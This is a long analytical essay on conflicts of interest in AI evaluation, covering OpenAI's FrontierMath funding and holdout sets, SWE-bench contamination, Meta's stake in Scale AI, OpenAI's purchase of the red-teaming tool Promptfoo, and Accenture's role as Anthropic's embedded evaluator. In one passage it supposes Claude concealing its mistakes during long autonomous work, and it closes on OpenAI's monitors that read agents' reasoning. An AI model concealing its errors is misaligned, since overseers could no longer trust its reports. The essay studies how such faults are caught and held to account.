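This insider testimony is stronger evidence than a motive alone, but nobody has produced a suppressed paper for outsiders to compare with what OpenAI published. Cunningham later joined METR and is the first-named author of its assessment of Anthropic. He knows how such research works inside a developer, and he has had a dispute with one of Anthropic's main rivals.

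### When a developer retires a benchmark

Developers can also influence how people measure progress by declaring that a public test no longer works. In 2024, OpenAI helped select the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects. According to Globaia, the best score has risen from 31% to 83%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and concluded that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that some of the benchmark's problems had been in leading models' training data. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, which it later declared flawed as well.

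About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty, which is enough to make comparisons between the best models unreliable. But OpenAI audited the problems that models failed, so it was bound to find mainly faults that lower scores. Problems whose tests accept wrong solutions would be among those that models passed. The finding about training works against OpenAI's interest, because it means that high scores, including its own, partly reflect memorization.

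Epoch AI also rated SWE-bench Verified as flawed in September 2026, so OpenAI is not the only source of that judgment. Anyone can check it against the benchmark's public problems and tests, but the Slack messages and work records behind Anthropic's index are not public.

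## Tests that developers paid for or bought: FrontierMath, Scale AI and Promptfoo

Anyone can check a public test, but developers can also train on it, deliberately or not, as happened when SWE-bench problems leaked into training data. Test makers can prevent this by keeping their questions secret, but then it matters who holds them. Hard questions are also expensive to write, and the companies most able and willing to pay for them are often the ones whose models will be tested.

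When a developer funds a test or buys into an evaluator, it can gain early access to the questions, the evaluator can lose its neutrality between the developer and its rivals, or everyone else can be left with one fewer independent supplier. Early access is the main issue with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded. Neutrality became the issue at Scale AI when Meta bought 49% of it, and Promptfoo stopped being an independent supplier when OpenAI bought the whole company.

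### Who commissioned FrontierMath, and who knew

Epoch AI, a non-profit, released FrontierMath on 7 November 2024. It had worked with more than 60 mathematicians on original problems, which ranged from hard undergraduate exercises to questions a doctoral student might explore. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. A model answers by submitting a short program, and a computer checks the output. At first the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

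Epoch did not mention OpenAI when it announced the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems, and could see them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI therefore had a bank of difficult questions with worked answers that its rivals lacked.

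The mathematicians had reason to expect more secrecy, because Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems or put them on shared online services. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer using the name Meemi, complained that many contributors had not known who was paying. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) identifies Meemi as an Epoch contractor. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support. The fifth did, on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and used FrontierMath to show what the model could do. Epoch explained who owned the problems and who could see them only after the complaints in January 2025.

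Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the post that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI company, but not systematically. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why contributors did not hear its name, but Epoch was responsible for not telling many of them that a developer was involved at all. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

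Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the partnership before the November launch, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. In the six weeks between the launch and the announcement, readers could assume that FrontierMath had no ties to any developer. Epoch did not disclose the conflict of interest, but its contract allowed it to publish scores, and there is no evidence that OpenAI stopped it from publishing any, including unfavourable ones.

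Some people on the forum cared less about the money than about how OpenAI might use the work. One commenter argued that mathematicians who thought they were helping to warn the public about dangerous AI had instead given a developer a better benchmark for improving its models. Another thought that the public gained more from knowing how capable models were than it lost from any acceleration of AI development. The mathematicians lacked the facts to weigh this for themselves.

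### What a developer can do with the questions

Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Besiroglu added that developers benefit from tests their models have never seen, since a contaminated test would mislead the developer too. One contributing mathematician was not reassured and asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept the agreement.

A developer can also gain from a test without training on it, by using its scores to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each with a 25% chance of solving any given problem, and runs them all on 240 problems. Luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, which is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75/240. The highest of 20 such scores averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The developer would therefore pick a version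 that scored about 30% but would average 25% on fresh problems. Real versions do differ in ability, so some of the gain would be genuine. Rivals without the questions couldn't do this as often, because they would have to ask Epoch for each score.

OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is plausible because Epoch was still collecting problems in the autumn of 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 that December. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before the announcement, so it could have used them.

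Epoch's safeguard was a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI. If a model does much better on the problems OpenAI can study than on the held-out ones, its score probably reflects more than mathematical skill. In a January 2025 reply, Besiroglu described the set as though it already existed. Around the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing the set, and Epoch said in its statement that it was finalising it. The economist Paul Romer criticised these accounts as muddled in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Epoch could not yet have used a finished holdout set to check the score OpenAI had announced in December.

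### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%

In the December announcement, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, while every other model then available scored below 2%. Glazer believed the result was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) describes the gap.

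There are several innocent explanations for the difference:

- Epoch tested a different version of the model. OpenAI said that the o3 it released was "tuned for speed", unlike the one it had demonstrated in December.
- OpenAI may have let its model work for longer. Chen had said openly that the 25% came from "aggressive" settings for the computing a model uses while answering.
- The software around the model may also have differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal scaffold, the program that runs a model and gives it tools.
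- The problems were not the same. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180, while Epoch used 290.

The change of problems probably explains only part of the gap. The released model scored 10% on 290 problems, so it solved about 29. The later core set had 300 problems, but Epoch had made ten public and left them out of its test. Suppose the core set still included all 180 of the earlier problems. Even if the 29 solved problems and the ten public ones all came from those 180, and the model would have solved the public ones too, its score on the earlier set would have been 39 out of 180, or about 22%. More realistic assumptions give a much lower figure. The model and its settings must therefore explain most of the difference, unless early access to the problems explains it.

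OpenAI's December results also included a lower score of no more than 10%, in line with what Epoch later found. OpenAI led with the higher score, which came from a system that customers never got. This is similar to an issuer advertising the better of two ratings, except that OpenAI published both. Comparing OpenAI's scores with Epoch's can't show whether access to the solutions helped, because too many other things changed.

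### What the held-out problems show

The later holdout results are better evidence. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a group of 50 harder problems that OpenAI also commissioned. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, in early 2026 OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It could also see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch reported GPT-5.4 Pro's results on each part.

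| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held the solutions out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

In the easier tiers, the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and in the hardest tier it did worse on them. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also showed no sign of an advantage on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

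These results are evidence against a large advantage, but they could easily miss a moderate one. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, luck would produce a gap of about 15 points or more in one comparison out of 20, so the observed ten-point gap could be luck or a real effect. OpenAI could also read the held-out problems in those tiers, but not their solutions, and could have had its own mathematicians solve them. The test in those tiers therefore measures only the advantage of having been given the solutions. Tier 4 provides a cleaner test because Epoch withheld the problems as well, but it has far fewer held-out problems.

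The two groups of problems might also differ in difficulty. Testing a rival's model would help settle this, since no rival had the solutions to either group. If Claude also scored ten points lower on the held-out problems, they are probably harder, and OpenAI's access doesn't explain the gap. Equal scores would strengthen the suspicion about OpenAI. Neither result would be evidence about o3, which OpenAI tested before Epoch had finished the holdout set.

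### The corrected benchmark and its saturation

Many of FrontierMath's questions or answers were also wrong, a problem unrelated to who could see them. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The new version has 338 problems, including 43 in Tier 4.

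OpenAI had found more errors than expected during its own testing, according to 量子位. Its access helped, because a developer that holds the official solution can compare it with its model's reasoning and see which is wrong, while a rival that receives only a score can't. But as with its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had more reason to look for errors that lowered its score. Epoch reduced the risk of one-sided corrections by reviewing the whole set. It had one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic look for possible errors, and mathematicians then checked the problems.

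The old errors could also help to detect a leak, because a model that had learned the official answers would repeat the wrong ones instead of solving those problems correctly. If OpenAI's older models reproduced wrong answers more often when OpenAI held the solution than when it didn't, that would be strong evidence that the solutions had reached the models. It would not be proof, because a model can make the same mistake as the mathematician who wrote the problem.

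The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June, against about 75% for OpenAI's. Anthropic's lead shows that a developer could do very well without the access OpenAI had, but GPT-5.5 might have scored even lower without that access.

OpenAI retook the lead in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, or 97.6% before rounding. Two of the 43 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so the model solved 40 of 41. By 12 September it had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. When Tier 4 launched 14 months earlier, the best score was about 5%. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts but that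 this solution was close to his own. The best models now miss too few Tier 4 problems for the test to rank them, so early access to the problems can do little to distort their ranking.

### What Epoch changed

After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors about a sponsor's funding and access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. Epoch now states on its FrontierMath results pages that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and gives the exact numbers in its report on GPT-5.4 Pro. These disclosures make the conflict easier to judge, although OpenAI kept its access.

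Epoch AI got better terms from xAI, which paid it in July 2025 to test Grok 4 and supplied the computing credits. Epoch disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would have published any result. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 Tier 4 problems, or 2%. Technical faults affected eight of the 48 attempts, and Epoch generally counted these as failures, so the scoring was not generous to xAI.

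*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark, a set of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and that nobody had solved as of August 2026. There were therefore no solutions for a sponsor to see in advance. The problems and the testing code are public. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Five models each got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, including two from Anthropic, solved none.

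Even here, an evaluator could favour a developer by giving its model more chances. Epoch made further attempts with Astra alone, some with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. If Epoch had added these to the official result, Astra's score would have risen from 3% to 7%, while its rivals would still have had only one try each. Epoch reported the extra attempts separately and said they were not part of the score. The problems will become less secure as solutions are published and future models learn them, so Epoch plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

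### Scale AI and Meta's rivals

Scale AI depends on several competing developers. It pays people to write, label and grade examples that developers use to train their models, and it tests models and publishes leaderboards. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, chose Scale as an outside evaluator. In June Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work.

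Meta's stake in Scale carried no votes, but Meta's rivals still had reason to worry, because a data supplier learns what its customers are trying to improve. If Google ordered thousands of worked solutions in organic chemistry, Scale would know where Google's next model was weak and roughly when Google hoped to fix it. An evaluator that tests unreleased models learns even more. Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data.

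Some customers still left. OpenAI confirmed within days that it was winding down its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to do the same. OpenAI also said that it had begun to withdraw before the deal, so Meta's purchase can't explain all of the lost business. The departures are good evidence that Scale lost independence in appearance, which matters for a company that needs competing developers to trust it with their secrets. They don't show that Scale passed information to Meta or marked down a competitor's model.

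Scale continued to publish leaderboards that ranked Meta's rivals. In September 2025 it released SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in February 2026, even though Meta half owned Scale and OpenAI had already cut back its data business with the company. The two decisions are compatible because outsiders can inspect a benchmark's public problems but can't confirm that Scale keeps a customer's plans secret.

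Readers have to take more on trust when a leaderboard's questions are private. Scale could help Meta without falsifying a score, by choosing to measure skills at which Meta's models do well or by letting Meta practise on the questions. Meta's stake creates these opportunities, but there is no evidence here that Scale has used them. Meta bought that stake only four months after the government chose Scale, so an agency that picks an evaluator for its independence needs to check again whenever the evaluator's ownership changes.

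### Promptfoo and its new owner

Promptfoo makes software that businesses use to test applications built on AI models. Its open-source tool can send an application prompts designed to make the application misbehave, a practice called red-teaming, and record which ones succeed. OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it was buying the company. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Promptfoo had raised $23.6 million from investors, including $18.4 million in July 2025. OpenAI did not disclose what it paid.

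OpenAI wanted Promptfoo for Frontier, its platform for businesses that build AI agents, launched on 5 February. SecurityWeek reports that Frontier will gain automated security tests, red-teaming, and features for reporting and tracing the results. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also made Codex Security, its product for finding flaws in software, more widely available. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* notes that Anthropic had launched a similar product in February. Developers are increasingly selling businesses both the AI and the tools for checking it.

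The conflict is clearest when a customer uses the tool to test its supplier. Suppose a bank uses Promptfoo to decide whether to build its website's chatbot on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Before March 2026, Promptfoo's maker had no model to sell, but now OpenAI owns the tool. OpenAI could tilt the comparison by updating the attacks that its own models resist and neglecting the rest, or by being slow to support a rival's new model. It could also do this unintentionally, since its engineers know their own models best.

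OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project alongside the paid features in Frontier. This makes the free tool less likely to disappear, but it could stay free and well maintained while becoming less useful for testing competitors. The open code offers some protection, because outsiders can check the attacks for bias and develop their own copy of the software. But attacks go out of date as models change, so an independent copy would need people and money to keep it current.

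OpenAI's purchase brought an outside tool into a company that sells models, and Anthropic did the reverse two months later when it handed over Petri. A developer can also take a smaller stake in a supplier that stays in business on its own, as Anthropic did with Goodfire, which builds tools for studying models' internal workings. Promptfoo is no longer an independent supplier, because OpenAI owns it, but the accounts of the deal don't establish whether its tests have become less fair. They date from the announcement, so they show what OpenAI promised but not whether it has kept the promise.

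Developers can also buy the platforms where evaluators share their work. In September 2026 Nvidia, which sells AI chips and makes its own models, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, which hosts many public evaluations. The purchase gives Nvidia an opportunity to favour its own models or its customers', but it is not evidence that Nvidia has done so.

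## Accenture inside Anthropic: an evaluator that is also a business partner

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI, but *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the assessors OpenAI named in November got less access than that.

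On 18 September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Accenture, a consulting company with about 799,000 employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the main terms. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as intended. Its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe models during training, follow release decisions and question staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work.

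Anthropic is hiring Accenture as an evaluator, whereas Meta bought half of Scale AI and OpenAI bought Promptfoo. Anthropic pays Accenture, as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Accenture also makes money by helping other companies use Anthropic's products, an interest that the rating agencies didn't have in the bonds they rated.

### The existing partnership

The two companies had become commercial partners nine months earlier. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that Accenture was setting up a business group devoted to Claude, with its own teams and sales effort, and training about 30,000 staff on the model. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, which Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment ever. The companies also planned joint products for banks, healthcare and governments, and both would pay for a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside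 Accenture.

Accenture confirmed that the deal would run for three years but wouldn't discuss its financial terms, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*. The deal should come up for renewal around December 2028, less than halfway through the five years of planned investment in evaluation. Accenture's sales staff would then be negotiating with Anthropic while its evaluators were reporting on Anthropic's models.

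By a rough estimate from Accenture's published figures, the commercial partnership could easily matter more to the company than the evaluation contract does, even though some of the partnership work would exist without Anthropic because clients could choose another developer's model. If all of a $1 billion investment by Anthropic went to Accenture in fees over five years, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture brings in about $88,000 per employee. If the 30,000 Claude-trained staff earned that average for the company and spent only a tenth of their time on Claude projects, those projects would bring in about $260 million a year. At half their time, the figure would be about $1.3 billion.

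### What a bad report would cost Accenture

Suppose Faculty's evaluators find that Claude sometimes conceals its mistakes when it works alone for several hours. If they publish this, a bank that has hired Accenture to automate its compliance checks with Claude may stop the project. Anthropic may delay a model that Accenture was preparing to sell, or look for a different evaluator. Accenture's own billion adds to the pressure not to publish, because it has spent heavily on embedded evaluation and would be hurt by losing the first developer to let its evaluators in.

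Accenture also has a good reason to look hard for such a fault. Its own developers rely on Claude Code, and its clients would blame it if a Claude project went wrong. But it could deal with most of that risk by telling Anthropic privately and waiting for a fix. The partnership therefore gives Accenture more reason to report the results of a strong test quietly or in mild language than to run a weak test.

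Accenture's work for other developers limits what it could lose. According to Business Insider, it announced a similar deal with OpenAI about a week before its December 2025 deal with Anthropic. If only Claude has the fault, Accenture can move the bank to an OpenAI model and keep the work. But publicising a fault common to all the leading models could hurt Accenture's entire AI business. Working for rivals also raises the problem Scale AI faced over its customers' secrets.

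Accenture's need to protect its reputation also limits its conflict of interest. About 9,000 clients pay for its advice, and a scandal could cost it far more than $200 million a year. In the legal notice attached to its announcement, Accenture lists damage to its reputation among the risks of developing and using AI. Rating agencies and accountants also argued that the need to protect their reputations would keep them honest.

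### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that critics of private AI evaluators compare them to accounting firms with conflicts of interest, and think only state regulation would be adequate. The best-known such firm is Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting.

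In February 2001, Andersen's senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year, according to a record of the meeting. The next month, Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass, an in-house accounting specialist, had objected to some of Enron's methods. That November, Enron admitted overstating several years of profits by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had lost its clients.

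The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was about half of 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion, so the firm had good reason to drop Enron rather than risk its reputation. But the Houston partners who ran the account had far more at stake, and they made many of the decisions. The same could happen at Accenture, where a contract worth 0.3% of revenue might provide most of one unit's work and determine the careers of the people who run it.

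Andersen might have gone easy on Enron just to keep the audit fee, so the scandal doesn't prove that consulting corrupted the audit. A ban on consulting would have left that incentive in place. Likewise, Anthropic would still be choosing and paying Accenture to evaluate it if the companies ended their commercial partnership.

Accenture is historically linked to these events because it grew out of Arthur Andersen's consulting arm, which became a separate unit called Andersen Consulting in 1989. The two businesses came into conflict, partly because Arthur Andersen built up a new consulting practice that competed with the old one. An arbitrator released Andersen Consulting from its ties to Arthur Andersen in 2000, and it took the name Accenture in January 2001. It had no part in auditing Enron, so this history doesn't count against its conduct.

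### What Congress banned

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars accounting firms from selling certain services to the public companies they audit. These include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets, running internal audits and acting as management. A firm may still do tax work for an audit client if the client's audit committee, made up of independent board members, approves it beforehand. It may also sell the banned services to companies it doesn't audit. An equivalent rule for AI would bar Accenture from evaluating Claude while building a business around it.

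Andersen sold its consulting to Enron, whereas Accenture mostly sells Claude projects to other companies, so the comparison isn't exact. A closer parallel is a separate SEC rule that bars U.S. auditors from direct business relationships with their audit clients. An auditor may buy a client's products as an ordinary customer but may not develop and sell products jointly with the client.

In 2004, an SEC administrative judge applied this principle to Ernst & Young, which had audited the software company PeopleSoft while the two jointly developed and marketed software. Ernst & Young's consultants had also earned large sums by installing PeopleSoft's products for other companies. The judge banned the firm from taking on new public audit clients for six months. The case concerned independence in appearance, because the judge's objection was to the business relationship rather than to errors in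 the audits. Such a rule might allow Accenture to use Claude Code if Accenture bought it on ordinary terms, but it probably would not allow Accenture's joint products and shared investments with Anthropic.

### Whether the fees made audits worse

Research on the services that Congress restricted has produced mixed results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, studied American companies soon after a new rule made them disclose what they paid their auditors. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services were more likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, and they made larger discretionary adjustments to their accounts. Both can be signs that managers have manipulated the figures and the auditor has let them.

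*Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) challenged this. It found that the result depended heavily on how researchers measured the adjustments, and that much of the link disappeared after allowing for each company's performance. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined a more direct sign of leniency. An auditor who doubts that a client will survive the coming year must say so in its opinion, and clients dislike this warning. Among companies in financial distress, auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to give it.

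*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar ones that didn't. Fees paid to auditors for designing financial systems and for internal audit, both of which Congress had banned, were not consistently linked to corrections. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor, which Congress still allowed, corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditor had learned more about the business. Fees for unspecified other services were associated with more corrections.

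Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) suggest in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* that earlier researchers may have looked at consulting fees from the wrong year. An auditor has more to gain from the consulting it hopes to sell next year than from work the client has already paid for. They found signs of weaker audits, before the 2002 law, at clients that went on to buy more from their auditor. Accenture likewise has future sales to gain from the company it evaluates until its commercial deal with Anthropic comes up for renewal.

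Taken together, these studies don't support the view that an evaluator with a second source of income will usually give false results, but they are less reassuring about AI than about accounting. Investors can sue an auditor, accounting standards set out what it must check, and bankruptcies and corrected accounts eventually expose some of its mistakes. AI evaluation has no settled standards, and the most important failures may be too rare to reveal that an evaluator was lenient.

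### Anthropic's case for the agreement

Anthropic says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. No settled system of that kind exists, and Anthropic considers the work too urgent to wait for one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, stresses that Anthropic made this concession in the same announcement as the payment. This candour is to Anthropic's credit, but disclosing the payment doesn't change the incentive it creates.

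There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic says it plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* notes that Anthropic was discussing pilots with METR and others, who would use their own money. Anthropic will keep training and releasing models in the meantime, and it says it remains responsible for their safety. Without that responsibility, a company could use an evaluator's approval as an excuse when something went wrong.

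The agreement isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic can bring in more evaluators and that Accenture expects to work with other developers "in similar capacities". More evaluators would make it harder for any one of them to hide a fault, provided each could publish. They would also address a concern of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who welcomed embedded evaluators but didn't want a handful of organisations to control oversight.

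Evaluators with no ties to developers are scarce. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, says there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies they examine. Accenture can supply far more staff and money than a small non-profit can, and Faculty already tests models for several leading developers. Other large consultancies may also have ties to developers. Cognizant, for example, also has a partnership to sell Claude to businesses.

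But a joint sales business is easier to avoid than crossed career paths. Anthropic and Accenture could also have kept both deals and reduced the conflict by separating Faculty's evaluators from the Claude business group, keeping the evaluators' pay independent of Claude sales and letting them publish without approval from Accenture's commercial side. According to NPR, neither company acknowledged or addressed the potential conflict in its press release. When NPR asked about it, Accenture pointed to those releases and Anthropic didn't respond.

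Separating evaluation from sales would be hard at the most senior level. Marc Warner runs the evaluating unit as Faculty's chief executive, and he is also chief technology officer of Accenture as a whole, which sells Claude.

### The researchers' letter

Also on 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions. The evaluating organisation should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, should have no other significant business with them, and should accept no payment or other reward that depends on what it finds.

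Accenture appears to meet the condition on ownership. It is publicly traded in New York, and neither company has suggested that Anthropic has any control over it.

Accenture fails the condition on other business unless its partnership with Anthropic is insignificant, which is hard to argue nine months after both companies advertised it as a major expansion. The partnership may be small relative to Accenture's $70 billion of revenue, but it involves 30,000 staff, almost 4% of Accenture's workforce, and Anthropic described itself as one of Accenture's "select strategic partners".

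Whether the deal meets the letter's condition on payment depends on how broadly one reads the condition. Nobody has reported a fee that falls if Accenture finds a fault, and such a term would be surprising. But the letter also rules out other rewards, and Anthropic can reward an evaluator whose findings suit it by renewing either agreement. If renewal counts as such a reward, almost any evaluator that a developer chooses and pays would fail the condition, even without a sales partnership.

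METR, by comparison, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It meets the conditions on ownership and contingent pay more clearly than Accenture does, and it has no comparable commercial partnership. But METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's staff and investors. The letter's conditions deal with money and control, so an evaluator could meet all three and still be reluctant to embarrass developers its staff are close to.

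### What has happened since

On 15 October, Anthropic reported that it had begun giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names Accenture and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio as evaluators, and says Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic says evaluators of advanced models need expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic considers evaluators independent if they hold no shares in the developer and don't depend on it financially or operationally. This test is looser than the one in the researchers' letter. Accenture has $70 billion in revenue, so it could do a great deal of business with Anthropic without depending on it, and could therefore meet Anthropic's requirement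 while failing the letter's.

Anthropic also sorted its evaluators into three tiers, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
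- At the middle one, they get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can dispute in public.
- At the highest, they have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

METR is the only evaluator at the highest tier, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic promised Accenture comparable access in September but hasn't said which tier Accenture is in. CNA reports that the partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. If that includes Accenture, it is probably in the lowest tier for now, because the middle tier's publication rights are much like METR's. Accenture would then need approval from Anthropic, its client and business partner, before publishing criticism. These terms may be temporary, since Anthropic has said it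 would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The examiners work for the regulator. A bank can't choose them or replace them with a more agreeable team, and they don't help sell its products. The comparison fits METR's access fairly well, but not Accenture's position.

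Neither company announced a start date in September, and Anthropic promised more details once the evaluation work began. No findings or list of tests from Accenture have come to light, so outsiders cannot check whether its results err in Anthropic's favour or its tests leave out a topic. There is also no sign of a suppressed report. The partnership creates an opportunity for biased results, omitted topics and suppressed reports. Suppression would be the easiest of these if the approval rule applies to Accenture.

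Having Accenture and METR examine the same model with the same access could provide evidence of whether Accenture's commercial relationship with Anthropic affects its findings. Only Accenture takes payment from Anthropic, just as only one of S&P and Moody's took payment from the companies it rated in the early 1970s. If Accenture's reports were consistently milder than METR's, the commercial relationship would be a plausible explanation, although differences in skill or method could also explain the gap. Both evaluators would need to publish in full, and so far only METR is known to have the right to publish without Anthropic's approval.

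## OpenAI's monitors and its outside assessors: who controls access and publication

OpenAI, like Anthropic, gives outside evaluators access on terms that it helps to write. Much of what they examine is the company's own safety tools, including the monitors that check its AI agents for misbehaviour. OpenAI builds and runs those monitors, and it also decides which outsiders may check them, which records they see and, in part, what they can publish.

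### What the monitors do, and who counts their misses

A monitor can read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, as well as its actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's pre-release tests didn't cover. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests, and added monitoring of whole "trajectories", judging a long series of steps together. It then restored limited access.

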